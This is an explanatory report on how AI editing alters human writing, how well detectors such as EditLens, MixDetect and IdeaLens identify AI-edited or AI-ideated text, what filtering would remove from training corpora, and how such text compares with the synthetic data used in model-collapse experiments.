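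A more serious problem is that embeddings distinguish poorly between agreement and disagreement. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports a similarity of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real", using a popular embedding model. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about grant funding, one saying that money "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated.

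Newer embedding models have the same weakness. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested three of them on finding arguments for or against a given claim. With the best of the three, almost 40% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Extra training on examples of both sides reduced this to 2% on similar material, but Sourati and colleagues used a general-purpose model.

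A score above 0.95 is therefore good evidence that a rewritten text is still about the same things, but weak evidence that it reaches the same conclusion. Human ratings of similarity averaged 2.97 out of 3, but they don't show whether conclusions survive, because all 20 pairs were Reddit stories, which rarely have a conclusion to reverse. The other study has the same weakness, because a long arrow on a map doesn't show that an author's opinion has changed. The better evidence for changed opinions comes from the neutral essays, which have a self-selection problem, and a handful of examples.

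Most likely, AI editing nearly always preserves the topic and the main points but sometimes changes how firmly the text states them. Neither study measured how often an ordinary edit weakens or reverses a conclusion, which would require people to read many arguments before and after editing. Both teams also used older or smaller models than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and the best models may be better at leaving an argument unchanged when told to.

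### Suggestions that arrive before the sentence

Comparing a draft with its edited version misses any influence that came before the draft. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words each as they typed, and could accept them by pressing the tab key.

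Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions, but these made up 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The suggestions had a Western slant. Pizza as the writer's favourite food and Christmas as their favourite festival were among the most common. With the suggestions, the Indians' essays became more like the Americans', both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. Some described Indian food and festivals as if for a foreign reader.

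Agarwal and colleagues compared whole, randomly assigned groups, so their result doesn't have the self-selection problem of the neutral essays. If an Indian writer starts a sentence about their favourite food and accepts the suggestion "pizza", the text gives a false fact about its author, and there is no earlier version to check, as there is when an editor replaces "old trousers" with "old clothes". Writers could prevent some of this by mentioning something Indian, which made the model's later suggestions more Indian. The Indian participants did have to correct suggestions slightly more often than the Americans, in 64% of tasks compared with 59%.

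### When a person edits the model's draft

People also revise drafts that models wrote. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid 18 professional writers to improve 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. About 80% were literary fiction, and the rest included travel writing, food writing and personal essays. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits, or between seven and eight for a typical paragraph of about 200 words.

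The writers sorted their edits into seven types of fault:

- clichés
- unnecessary explanation
- overly ornate prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward word choice
- inconsistent tenses

All three models' writing had these faults, although the prompt included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. An editor can fix most of the faults by cutting or rephrasing, but can fix a lack of detail only by adding something. One paragraph described a father and daughter at a Japanese restaurant, with clinking chopsticks and a chef with twinkling eyes. The writer who edited it added that the two had been having dinner there for two years, since the mother's death.

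Readers with writing expertise generally preferred the professionals' versions to the model-edited ones, and the model-edited ones to the originals. But the professionals replaced only the phrases they selected, so the rest of the text remained the model's. They also spent about seven minutes on each paragraph, which is probably far more than most people spend on a blog post. The language students in *Product vs. Process* revised more lightly, and their finished compositions were still mostly the model's words.

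Years before ChatGPT, many translators were already post-editing, which means correcting a machine's translation instead of starting from the original. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited translations with ones that people had made from scratch. The post-edited ones were simpler, more standardised and closer to the patterns of the source language. Translations of any kind tend to have these features, but post-editing made them stronger. This is probably because post-editors correct errors but leave acceptable wording alone, so many of the machine's choices remain. Language models translate much better than the systems of 2019, so post-editors have even less reason to make changes.

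### What is left of the author

Much of a person's own material can survive even heavy editing, as the student essays show. The student who was wary of self-driving cars began with a true story. On a roommate's birthday, friends driving to meet them skidded into a tree and were badly hurt. GPT-5 mini revised the essay under all five instructions, from grammar correction to expansion. Every version kept the accident, the statistic that human error causes 81% of crashes, the point about disabled passengers and the student's unwillingness to buy such a car.

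Some traces of personality also survive. After models rewrote the texts in Sourati and colleagues' study, those by people who scored high on neuroticism still contained more negative emotion words, and those by people who placed a high moral value on purity still said more about religion. The classifiers' predictions about authors also remained better than chance. Much of this information probably comes from what people choose to write about, which an editor has little reason to change.

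AI editing is more likely to change the reasons for an opinion than the opinion itself. The student wouldn't buy a self-driving car partly because driving was "calming and enjoyable". The general revision kept the refusal but replaced that reason with unsolved technical, legal and educational problems.

The model also added details the student had not given. The student never said what caused the accident, but in the general revision the model blamed the road, impaired judgement and a moment's inattention. In the expanded version, the student remembers "how ordinary that trip felt", with people laughing and distracted, although the student had not been in the car.

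## Can AI-assisted text be detected and filtered out?

Developers can filter out most text that AI has heavily rewritten, perhaps half of the text it has lightly corrected, and very little of the text for which it supplied only ideas. The best detectors for this purpose were trained on pairs of human drafts and their AI-edited versions. Most others were trained only to tell human text from AI-generated text, and they give erratic results on anything in between. Even with an accurate filter, deleting an AI-edited page also deletes whatever its author had to say.

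### Why detectors built for generated text miss edited text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is usually easier to predict than a person's. When a model edits a person's draft, it changes the wording but often keeps the author's facts, order of points and unusual details, which may keep the text hard to predict.

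*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a new detector of this type. A language model estimates the probability of each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the token just before it. The difference is the gain from the wider context. The detector adds up these gains, subtracts the total expected under the model, and treats a high result as a sign of AI. Human drafts that AI had edited scored close to unedited human drafts. With the false positive rate limited to 5%, the detector caught 62% of the texts that had begun as AI drafts, but only 7% of the texts whose final wording came from AI. It probably wouldn't flag Colin's radiator page, since he wrote the draft.

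AI-generated and AI-edited texts also differ in style. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that AI-generated texts use a wider variety of words than human ones and use them more evenly. When AI edited a human text, variety rose only slightly and evenness fell. The paper identifies the share of content words as the strongest sign of editing, but this result is hard to rely on because the main text reports a large fall in that share, while the appendix reports mostly small rises.

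Detectors that learn from labelled examples have a different weakness. Their scores tend to cluster near 0 (human) and 1 (AI) because their training texts have only those two labels. When Thai and colleagues ran the Pangram detector of the time on texts with increasing amounts of AI polish, almost every score was close to 0 or 1.

Detectors often disagree about whether lightly polished text is AI-generated. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran 12 detectors on the results. After minimal polishing by GPT-4o, the share of texts flagged ranged from 10% to 75%, depending on the detector. Saha and Feizi count flags on minimally polished texts as false positives because a person wrote the texts. For a developer who wants to remove all AI-edited text, these flags would be correct, but they would give little indication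 of how much AI had changed the text. One detector, for example, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing.

### Training on the size of the edit

EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built, predicts how much AI changed a text. They collected human reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before ChatGPT, and had three commercial models edit them. The full list of editing instructions had 303 entries, from fixing grammar to adding sensory detail. For each pair, they compared the embeddings of the draft and the edited version, and took 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance between them. They then converted the distance to a target score:

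target = (distance − 0.03) ÷ (0.15 − 0.03)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. An edit that moves a text by 0.09 has a target of 0.5.

Thai and colleagues then trained a language model to predict this target from the edited text alone. This is a regression task because the target is a number rather than a class. They needed the draft only to calculate the target, so the trained detector works on a web page whose draft is lost.

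Without the draft, even a perfect detector can only estimate a text's target score. Its best estimate is the average target over all the ways the text could have been produced. Suppose half the people who publish a certain kind of tidy paragraph wrote it unaided, with a target of 0, and the other half had a model rewrite theirs, with a target of 0.8. The best score is then 0.4, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

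This method suits text in which the person's work and the model's are inseparable. When a model paraphrases a whole page, for example, every sentence combines the person's idea with the model's wording. If a person instead writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, a detector could in principle find the boundary.

In a test, EditLens correctly classified 90% of texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, compared with 75% for the commercial detector GPTZero and 73% for Pangram. On unfamiliar material, its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed texts and wrong flags, fell from 0.90 to 0.87 for emails and to 0.85 for texts by a model not in its training data.

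EditLens is designed to ignore the smallest edits. Thai and colleagues set the lower limit at 0.03 because they consider a text entirely human if AI only corrected a typo or added a comma. But negation changes embeddings only slightly, so an edit that reverses a conclusion by changing a few words could also fall below the limit. Training would then teach the detector to classify the reversed argument as entirely human.

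Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, apply a similar method to single words. They matched the words of each draft with those of its edited version, and trained a model to estimate whether AI had changed a word and, if so, how much. The overall score for a text is:

amount of editing = share of words affected × average strength of the changes

EditLens gives one score for the whole text, so it can't distinguish light changes to 60% of the words, with an average strength of 0.2, from strong changes to 20% of the words, with an average strength of 0.6. Both score 0.12. MixDetect can distinguish these cases, but it can't mark deletions because a deleted word leaves nothing to mark. In Colin's page, MixDetect might flag "stain permanently", but not the places where the page used to mention his hat and his years of using the wrong tool.

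### A test on 273,420 edited texts

Shan and colleagues ran a larger test of EditLens, using one of its smaller public versions. They took 1,000 human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and a server for scientific papers, and had three models edit each one under 31 instructions. Each instruction had three versions, asking for changes to 30%, 50% or 70% of the text. After setting aside some texts to train and test classifiers, they had 273,420 edited texts to analyse.

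They measured performance mainly by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen edited text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A classifier using 14 style features, such as word variety and sentence length, had an AUC of 0.80, and EditLens had 0.97. The practical difference is larger than the gap in AUC. At a false positive rate of 5%, EditLens caught 91% of the edited texts and the style classifier caught 34%. At 1%, EditLens caught 76% and the style classifier caught 18%.

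EditLens had some advantages in this test. The editing instructions came from its own test set, so it had not trained on them, but it had trained on very similar ones. Some of the stories came from the same Reddit forum as part of its training data. The AUC and the 91% are based on edited versions of only 20 human originals. However, none of the three editing models had contributed to EditLens's training, so it does seem to work on text edited by models it has not trained on.

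Most of the editing was also heavy. In 87% of the full collection, the models had changed between 40% and 80% of the words. EditLens did much worse on the few texts with light edits:

| Edit ratio | Number of texts | Share that EditLens recognised as edited |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 6,416 | 47% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 25,789 | 88% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 96,223 | 96% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 141,718 | 99% |
| 0.8 and above | 3,274 | 98% |

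Colin's page has an edit ratio of about 0.6, a range in which EditLens rarely fails, but its 63 words provide little evidence for any detector.

In a separate three-way classification, EditLens labeled 42% of the grammar corrections as human. Ordinary proofreading is probably even harder to detect, because the grammar instruction in this experiment also asked for changes to at least 30% of the text.

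### Light corrections and half-edited pages

Newer commercial detectors also miss many light edits. In *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), Pangram 4 flagged 55% of student essays after a model made minor corrections and 94% after a model fully rewrote them.

Many pages contain both AI-edited and untouched sentences. To study such pages, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues built OpAI-Bench, described in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026). They had models edit each of almost 16,000 human documents in eight steps, raising the share of AI-edited sentences from 0% to 100%. The partly edited versions were often harder to detect than either the original or the fully edited text. For example, Fast-DetectGPT, which classifies text by how predictable its words are, was correct on 84% of the original student essays, 8% of the half-edited ones and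 12% of the fully edited ones.

The type of edit also affects detection. At the halfway step, the models had to shorten the sentences. In further tests that kept the share of edited sentences constant, shortening was generally harder to detect than expansion. This makes sense because shortening mostly removes words, while expansion adds model-generated ones.

Better training may solve part of this problem. Bsharat and colleagues trained detectors on OpAI-Bench, and these were generally more stable across the eight steps. The team did not test EditLens. In Shan and colleagues' collection, EditLens misclassified only 4% of the texts that AI had made more concise as human-written. But AI had edited those texts in full, so it is unclear how well EditLens would do on a page where AI had shortened only half the sentences.

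### Filtering a million documents

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents, of which 300,000 were edited by AI and 700,000 were written by people unaided. A filter with the 91% detection rate and 5% false positive rate deletes 273,000 of the edited documents and 35,000 of the unaided ones. Of the 692,000 documents left, 27,000, or about 4%, are AI-edited.

Now suppose the editing is light or unfamiliar and the filter catches only 40% of the edited documents, a little below the 47% for texts with an edit ratio of up to 0.2. Then 180,000 of the 845,000 remaining documents, or about 21%, are edited.

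| Detection rate | False positive rate | Unaided documents deleted | Edited documents left | Edited share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0 | 300,000 | 30% |
| 91% | 5% | 35,000 | 27,000 | 4% |
| 76% | 1% | 7,000 | 72,000 | 9% |
| 40% | 5% | 35,000 | 180,000 | 21% |

A real corpus would contain both heavily and lightly edited documents. If there were equal numbers of each, and the filter caught 91% of the heavily edited ones and 40% of the lightly edited ones, about 13% of the remaining documents would be AI-edited. The edited documents that got through would mostly be those that AI had changed least, so the filter would remove a larger share of the AI's wording than of the AI-edited documents.

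### Human editing can also set off detectors

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the false positive rate, which can vary widely. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 documents from a company whose human editors improve the English of non-native writers. Each document had two versions, one from before editing and one from after. For documents from 2018 to 2022, when AI help was rare, the false positive rate on the unedited versions ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The most extreme rates may partly reflect the study's use of the same threshold for all 13 detectors.

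Professional editing made some detectors more likely to flag human text as AI-generated and others less likely. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of MAGE, a detector trained on labelled examples, fell from 17% to 8%. A developer therefore can't assume that polished human writing always looks artificial, or apply the same correction to every detector's results. One of the three researchers works for the editing company, and the study didn't test EditLens or any commercial detector.

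Training a detector on AI edits may make it less sensitive to human edits. Bao and colleagues ran MixDetect on the first draft, a human revision and an AI-edited version of each of 86 essays. The average score was 0.011 for both the first drafts and the human revisions, and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the test did not cover professional editing of human drafts.

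### What would a filter delete?

In the example with the 91% detection rate, the filter deletes 308,000 documents, all of them drafted by people. Colin's page is typical. Deleting it removes the chatbot's phrasing, but also the advice of a plumber who learned from his own mistakes. With so little new web text left to collect, almost a third of a corpus would be hard to replace.

Filtering out AI-assisted text would disproportionately remove writing by people who rely on AI to write well in a second language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 37% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 had AI help, compared with 72% from other countries. If a filter caught 91% of the AI-assisted papers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would delete about 37% of papers from the first group and 67% from the second. Models trained on the remaining papers would learn a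 larger share of their biomedicine from native speakers.

Developers could avoid some of this by deleting AI-generated text and keeping AI-edited text, though they would also keep the model's wording in the edited pages. EditLens alone is not ideal for separating the two, because it often mistakes heavy editing for generation. In Shan and colleagues' test, its AUC on this task was only 0.85, compared with 0.98 for the simple style classifier and 0.99 for the two combined.

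The false positive rate may also change over time. Detectors are trained mainly on human writing that predates ChatGPT. If people have since picked up habits from chatbots, detectors will flag more of their unaided writing. If the false positive rate in the example rose from 5% to 15%, the filter would delete 105,000 unaided documents instead of 35,000, but the edited share of the remainder would rise only from 3.9% to 4.3%. A developer who watched only that share could easily miss the problem. The filter would also delete the unaided texts that most resembled AI writing, so the remaining corpus would make human writing look more old-fashioned than it is.

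It is hard to tell whether this has begun. In Park and colleagues' data, professional editing changed most detectors' scores less in 2023–2025 than before. Authors may have been sending in drafts that AI had already polished, or people's own style may have changed, and the data can't distinguish the two. To measure false positives on recent writing, researchers need recent texts they know were written without AI, and they can no longer simply take these from the web.

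### When AI supplied only the ideas

Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer scientists write 50 short stories in person, to reduce the chance that anyone used AI for the writing. Each writer received only the outline of an AI-generated story and wrote a new version from scratch, so the ideas still came from AI. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of these stories and EditLens flagged none.

Rajendhran and colleagues' own detector, IdeaLens, flagged 68%. It uses a language model to reduce a document to an outline of its points, in order, with a short description of each. A second model judges whether the outline looks human. They trained this second model on outlines of a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI-generated. They found that AI ideas more often had details that could apply to anything, such as a speaker's "premium audio fidelity". Human ideas more often included drawbacks,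 such as a camera hatch that won't open when the camera is on a tripod.

AI-supplied ideas can therefore be detected to some extent, but these stories were a favourable case because the writers followed a complete AI plan. Someone who asks a chatbot for a counterargument may take only a single point from it. The sample was also only 50 stories, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 54% to 79%. The method is expensive because a language model has to read every document. Rajendhran and colleagues spent about $66,000 building their collection of a million outlines. At that rate, a billion documents would cost about $66 million, although a filter could skip some of the steps.

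IdeaLens could be more useful for deciding which AI-edited pages to keep. It classified 95% of human documents as human after AI had polished or paraphrased them, compared with 44% for Pangram 4. A developer who cared more about people's views than their phrasing could use IdeaLens to keep pages like Colin's.

But an AI-like idea can still be the author's sincere opinion. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. He replied, "Of course I used AI", and the editor of the opinion pages defended the piece as his genuine view. IdeaLens estimated a 98% probability that the ideas in the piece came from AI. Even if they did, Druckenmiller may have read the argument and agreed with it.

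### Which kinds of help can a filter catch?

In tests, current detectors miss roughly half of the text that AI has lightly corrected, and they probably miss more in practice, so developers can filter out only some of it. This matters little when a model has only fixed the spelling, but more when it has also changed the argument.

Heavy AI rewriting in English can mostly be detected. EditLens catches nearly all texts in which AI has changed more than 40% of the words, as long as the developer accepts some false positives. None of these tests covers translation, so it is not known whether AI translation can be detected.

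Text drafted by AI is easy to detect if the person changes little, but careful revision makes detection harder. When experts edited AI-generated texts, their EditLens scores fell by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 89% of the texts scoring lower after editing.

The claim still holds in practice for help with ideas. IdeaLens can recognise many complete AI plans, but no detector has been shown to find a single argument borrowed from AI in a text that a person wrote themselves. The evidence of such help is in the chat or a log of the writing process, which web crawlers never collect.

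## How does it differ from the synthetic data in model-collapse research?

In most experiments on model collapse, each model trains on text that an earlier model wrote alone, then writes the training text for the next. With AI-assisted text, a person contributes something to every page, decides whether to publish it, and later writes new ones, so a runaway decline is much less likely. But AI editing can still make some ways of writing rarer in the training data. Developers could easily miss this because the pages aren't labeled as AI-assisted and the usual measures of model quality are averages over all text.

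### How rare things disappear

In the best-known study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues train a first model on human text and have it generate a data set of the same size. A second model trains on the generated data and produces the data for a third, and so on. In early collapse, the models lose information about the tails of the distribution, which contain the rare words, views and styles. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

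The main cause is chance. Suppose one page in 1,000 recommends a particular cure for radiator sludge, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it generates 1,000 pages, the probability that none mentions the cure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model can't learn about the cure, and neither can any later model. Each generation can lose cures in this way but can't recover them, so eventually only one is left. The probability that this cure is the one left equals its original share, 0.1%.

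Larger samples reduce this kind of error. Shumailov and colleagues also describe two kinds that no amount of data removes. A model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training method may fail to find the best version of the model.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, fine-tuned (trained further) on Wikipedia articles. Each model read 64-token passages from the original articles and wrote the next 64 tokens, and these continuations became the next model's training data. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Over nine generations without any original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

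The models in this experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and tends to produce repetitive text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) reports a similar experiment with two small models and six ways of choosing words. With beam search, the perplexity of the newer model, SmolLM2, rose from 13.4 to 88.9 over nine generations. When it picked words at random according to their probabilities, perplexity rose only to 14.8. The older GPT-2 got much worse with either method. Beam search is rarely used for open-ended writing, as Drayson and colleagues note, so the original experiment probably overstates how fast models would decline in practice.

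### Replacement and accumulation

In Shumailov's main experiment, each generation's data replaces the earlier data. The web works differently, because Colin's old posts stay online when he publishes new ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's data is added to all the earlier data.

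The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate as many new stories as the collection contained. Under replacement, the models got worse at predicting the original stories, and by the eighth generation one produced the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment contains no human text, but the original stories stand in for the human data.

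The mathematical explanation uses linear regression instead of language. Each data point has d numbers as inputs and one number as a label. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². A model estimates the weights from T data points, then produces labels for the next round by applying its estimates and adding fresh noise. The expected squared error of the nth model is:

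replacement: error = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: error = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each new batch of synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the batches accumulate instead, the nth batch is only 1/n of the training data and adds 1/n² as much squared error as the first. The total then never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. If the first model's squared error is 0.1, the hundredth model's is 10 under replacement and 0.16 under accumulation.

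In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) analyses similar simple models and proves that they collapse unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data. The thesis is also a rare example of labelled AI-assisted text, because Ott declares at the start that Grammarly and ChatGPT were used to help with editing and clarity. If a developer's software split the thesis into passages, nearly all of them would lose that label.

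Accumulating training data does not always prevent decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the training set grow every round, but this only partly explains their result, since a growing set of purely synthetic stories still led to decline. Drayson and colleagues instead drew limited samples from each source and found that adding text from earlier generations made little difference.

A model can also lose rare features without much change in its average error. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error. The later models still produced varied faces, but they no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

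### Can a small share of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also use linear regression, but mix real and synthetic data in a single round. They count as synthetic any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data used for testing. AI-edited text fits this definition, however much of it a person wrote. When there is far more data than the model needs, the extra error is roughly:

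extra error ≈ (synthetic share)² × mismatch

The mismatch measures how much the link between inputs and labels differs between the two kinds of data. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't reduce the extra error this causes, so the model eventually stops improving. Collapse here means that the model stops improving for this reason, even if the effect is tiny. At a synthetic share of 1%, the extra error is 0.0001 times the mismatch. At 30%, it is 0.09 times the mismatch, or 900 times as much.

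The mismatch is a squared distance, so if AI editing moves text half as far from human writing as full generation does, the extra error is a quarter as large. The formula also assumes that all synthetic data differ from the real data in the same way. If every text differed in its own way, the differences would largely cancel out. This assumption fits AI editing quite well, because the three models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested all moved student essays in much the same direction. But the formula is for linear regression, so it can't predict the size of the effect in a language model.

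*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows that, in a statistical model of language, training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse. Training on a mix of real and synthetic data can keep the results close to the original distribution if the synthetic share is small enough.

### Eight meanings of collapse

These studies seem to disagree partly because they use the word "collapse" differently. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers counted the increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau in the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

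Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this case and identify eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern average error, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. Four concern the data that models generate:

- the variation shrinks towards zero
- whole groups of similar data vanish or blur together
- the tails vanish
- the models produce things that never occur in real data

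In the eighth, extra data improves a model less than it used to.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error, because developers keep their old data and are getting better at filtering. They do expect models to lose some of the tails, but can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer and several of these colleagues have also published research in favour of accumulation, so their forecast isn't an independent verdict on that dispute. But the missing glasses are consistent with their concern about the tails.

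They also estimate how long total collapse would take in the simplest case, where models lose rare items only by chance. The expected number of generations is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With a web-sized dataset, developers could train trillions of successive models before noticing total collapse. Rare items would disappear far sooner, and their loss is the main concern with AI-assisted text.

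### What a human author adds

Two other studies use data closer to AI-assisted text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, edit existing texts instead of generating new ones. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, have a model rewrite web pages. The table compares the assumptions in these studies and the earlier experiments with what happens on the web.

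| Setting | Human input to each text | Human selection | Fresh human text | One model or many | Is the origin known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted text on the web | A draft, notes, revisions or a request | The author decides what to keep and publish | Yes | Many | Rarely |
| Shumailov and colleagues | Only the passage to continue | None | None; some runs reuse 10% of the original | One, retrained each round | Yes |
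| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | None | None | None; the original data stay | One, retrained each round | Yes |
| Drayson and colleagues | The first half | None; a detector selects texts | None; the same human texts return | One, retrained each round | Hidden during training |
| Zhu and colleagues, edited data | Most of the words | None | None; the same texts return | One editing model | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues, rephrased data | The content of the page | None | Single round, mixed with ordinary web pages | One main rewriting model | Yes |

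A made-up example shows how much human drafts can matter. Suppose each model's style is one unit further from human writing than its training text was, and each new model trains only on the latest texts. If models write everything, the texts move one unit further from human writing each generation, without limit. Suppose instead that people write the drafts as they always have, and AI editing moves each draft 60% of the way towards the model's style. The texts are then 0.6 units from human writing in the first generation, 0.96 in the second and 1.18 in the third, and the distance never exceeds 1.5. If editing moves drafts 90% of the way, the limit is 9. Heavy AI drafting is therefore much closer to the collapse experiments than light editing is. These limits hold only if people's own drafts don't shift towards the models' style.

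New drafts can also bring back what a sample missed. If a crawl happened to include no page with the phrase "black as your hat", plumbers could still use it the following year. In Shumailov's experiment, no one writes new text that could reintroduce the phrase.

AI editing creates a different problem, which more data can't solve. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 drafts, and people publish a billion pages. Without AI, about 100,000 pages would contain the phrase, and chance would change that number by only a few hundred. If half the authors use an AI editor that always removes the phrase, about 50,000 pages would contain it. A model trained on all the published pages would still learn the phrase, but as something half as common as it is in the drafts.

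Human selection can reduce or increase this effect. Colin restored "old trousers" after the chatbot had changed it to "old clothes". But if most people accept whichever version sounds more polished, their choices will favour the same style. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering to future work, and in the other experiments in the table, nobody approves a text before a model trains on it.

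Using many models could also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety among models reduces knowledge collapse, a continual narrowing of ideas. For edited text, the benefit depends on how differently the models edit. Models from three different companies provide less variety if they all remove pronouns and add adjectives.

### When nobody knows which texts are synthetic

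In most collapse experiments, the researchers know where every text came from. Drayson and colleagues instead used a detector to estimate the probability that a model had generated each text, and trained more often on the texts that looked human. With equal amounts of human and generated text, this prevented collapse over nine generations of models. The resulting models were slightly better than models trained only on the human texts.

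Perplexity was 1.5% to 7.4% lower than with ordinary training on the same mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons, and 26% lower in the other. These conditions were fairly easy for a detector because the second half of each text was either all human-written or all generated.

Sampling pages according to a detector's score could suit AI-assisted text better than a filter that deletes whole pages. Colin's page might get a middling score and appear less often in training rather than be removed. This would require scores that rise with the amount of AI editing. Drayson and colleagues trained their detector only on human and machine-generated text, so a detector like EditLens would work better here.

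### From generated text to edited text

Zhu and colleagues provide the closest formal model of AI editing. They first tested fully generated text by training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on mixtures of Dolma, a large and mainly human collection, and Cosmopedia, which was generated by the Mixtral model. Each mixture contained 8.4 billion tokens, and GPT-2 went through it five times. The table shows GPT-2's perplexity on two collections it had not trained on.

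| Synthetic share | Wikipedia articles | RedPajama, a mixed web collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.6 | 32.3 |
| 25% | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 37.7 |
| 75% | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| 100% | 128.1 | 96.0 |

Replacing three-quarters of the human text with synthetic text raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 24%. Replacing the last quarter almost tripled it. Keeping a quarter of the human text therefore prevented most of the damage. The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the synthetic text itself, because adding synthetic text always meant removing human text.

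The same models did almost equally well on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their average scores ranged from 40.3% to 41.7%, and the model trained on 75% synthetic text scored higher than the one trained on 25%. A developer who checked only such tests could miss that a model had become worse at predicting how people write.

Zhu and colleagues then turned to editing. Their method uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to calculate the probability of every token in an existing text, given the tokens before it. The rule is:

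- if the probability is below 0.99, keep the token
- if it is 0.99 or more, draw a new token from the model's eight most likely choices

This rule, applied literally, would change very few tokens. If a model gives a token a probability of at least 0.99, a new draw has at least a 99% chance of returning the same token. In one data set, 12.5% of tokens met this threshold, so at most about one token in 800 should change. Yet the paper's example of an edit shortens a seven-word phrase to "quantify unique words", which is impossible if the method only swaps one token for another, so it is unclear what kind of editing the experiments tested.

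Training on the edited data gave small gains. For a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch, the average test score rose from 32.75 with the original data to 33.11 with the edited data. For an existing model given further training on biomedical text, it rose from 38.83 to 40.89.

### What the error bound needs

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that editing avoids collapse, using the same linear regression as Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In each round, the current model gives some data points new labels, with fresh noise, and leaves the others alone. The next model trains on the result. The published bound is:

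error ≤ 2σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

This is twice the first model's error, however many rounds there are, whereas under replacement the error is n times the first model's.

The bound depends on the proof's assumption that no point is edited in more than one round, so each label has its original noise and at most one later addition. The points that the model leaves alone limit the error. If the model edits every point in every round, none of the old labels survive, and the process is exactly the replacement regime, with an error that grows with n.

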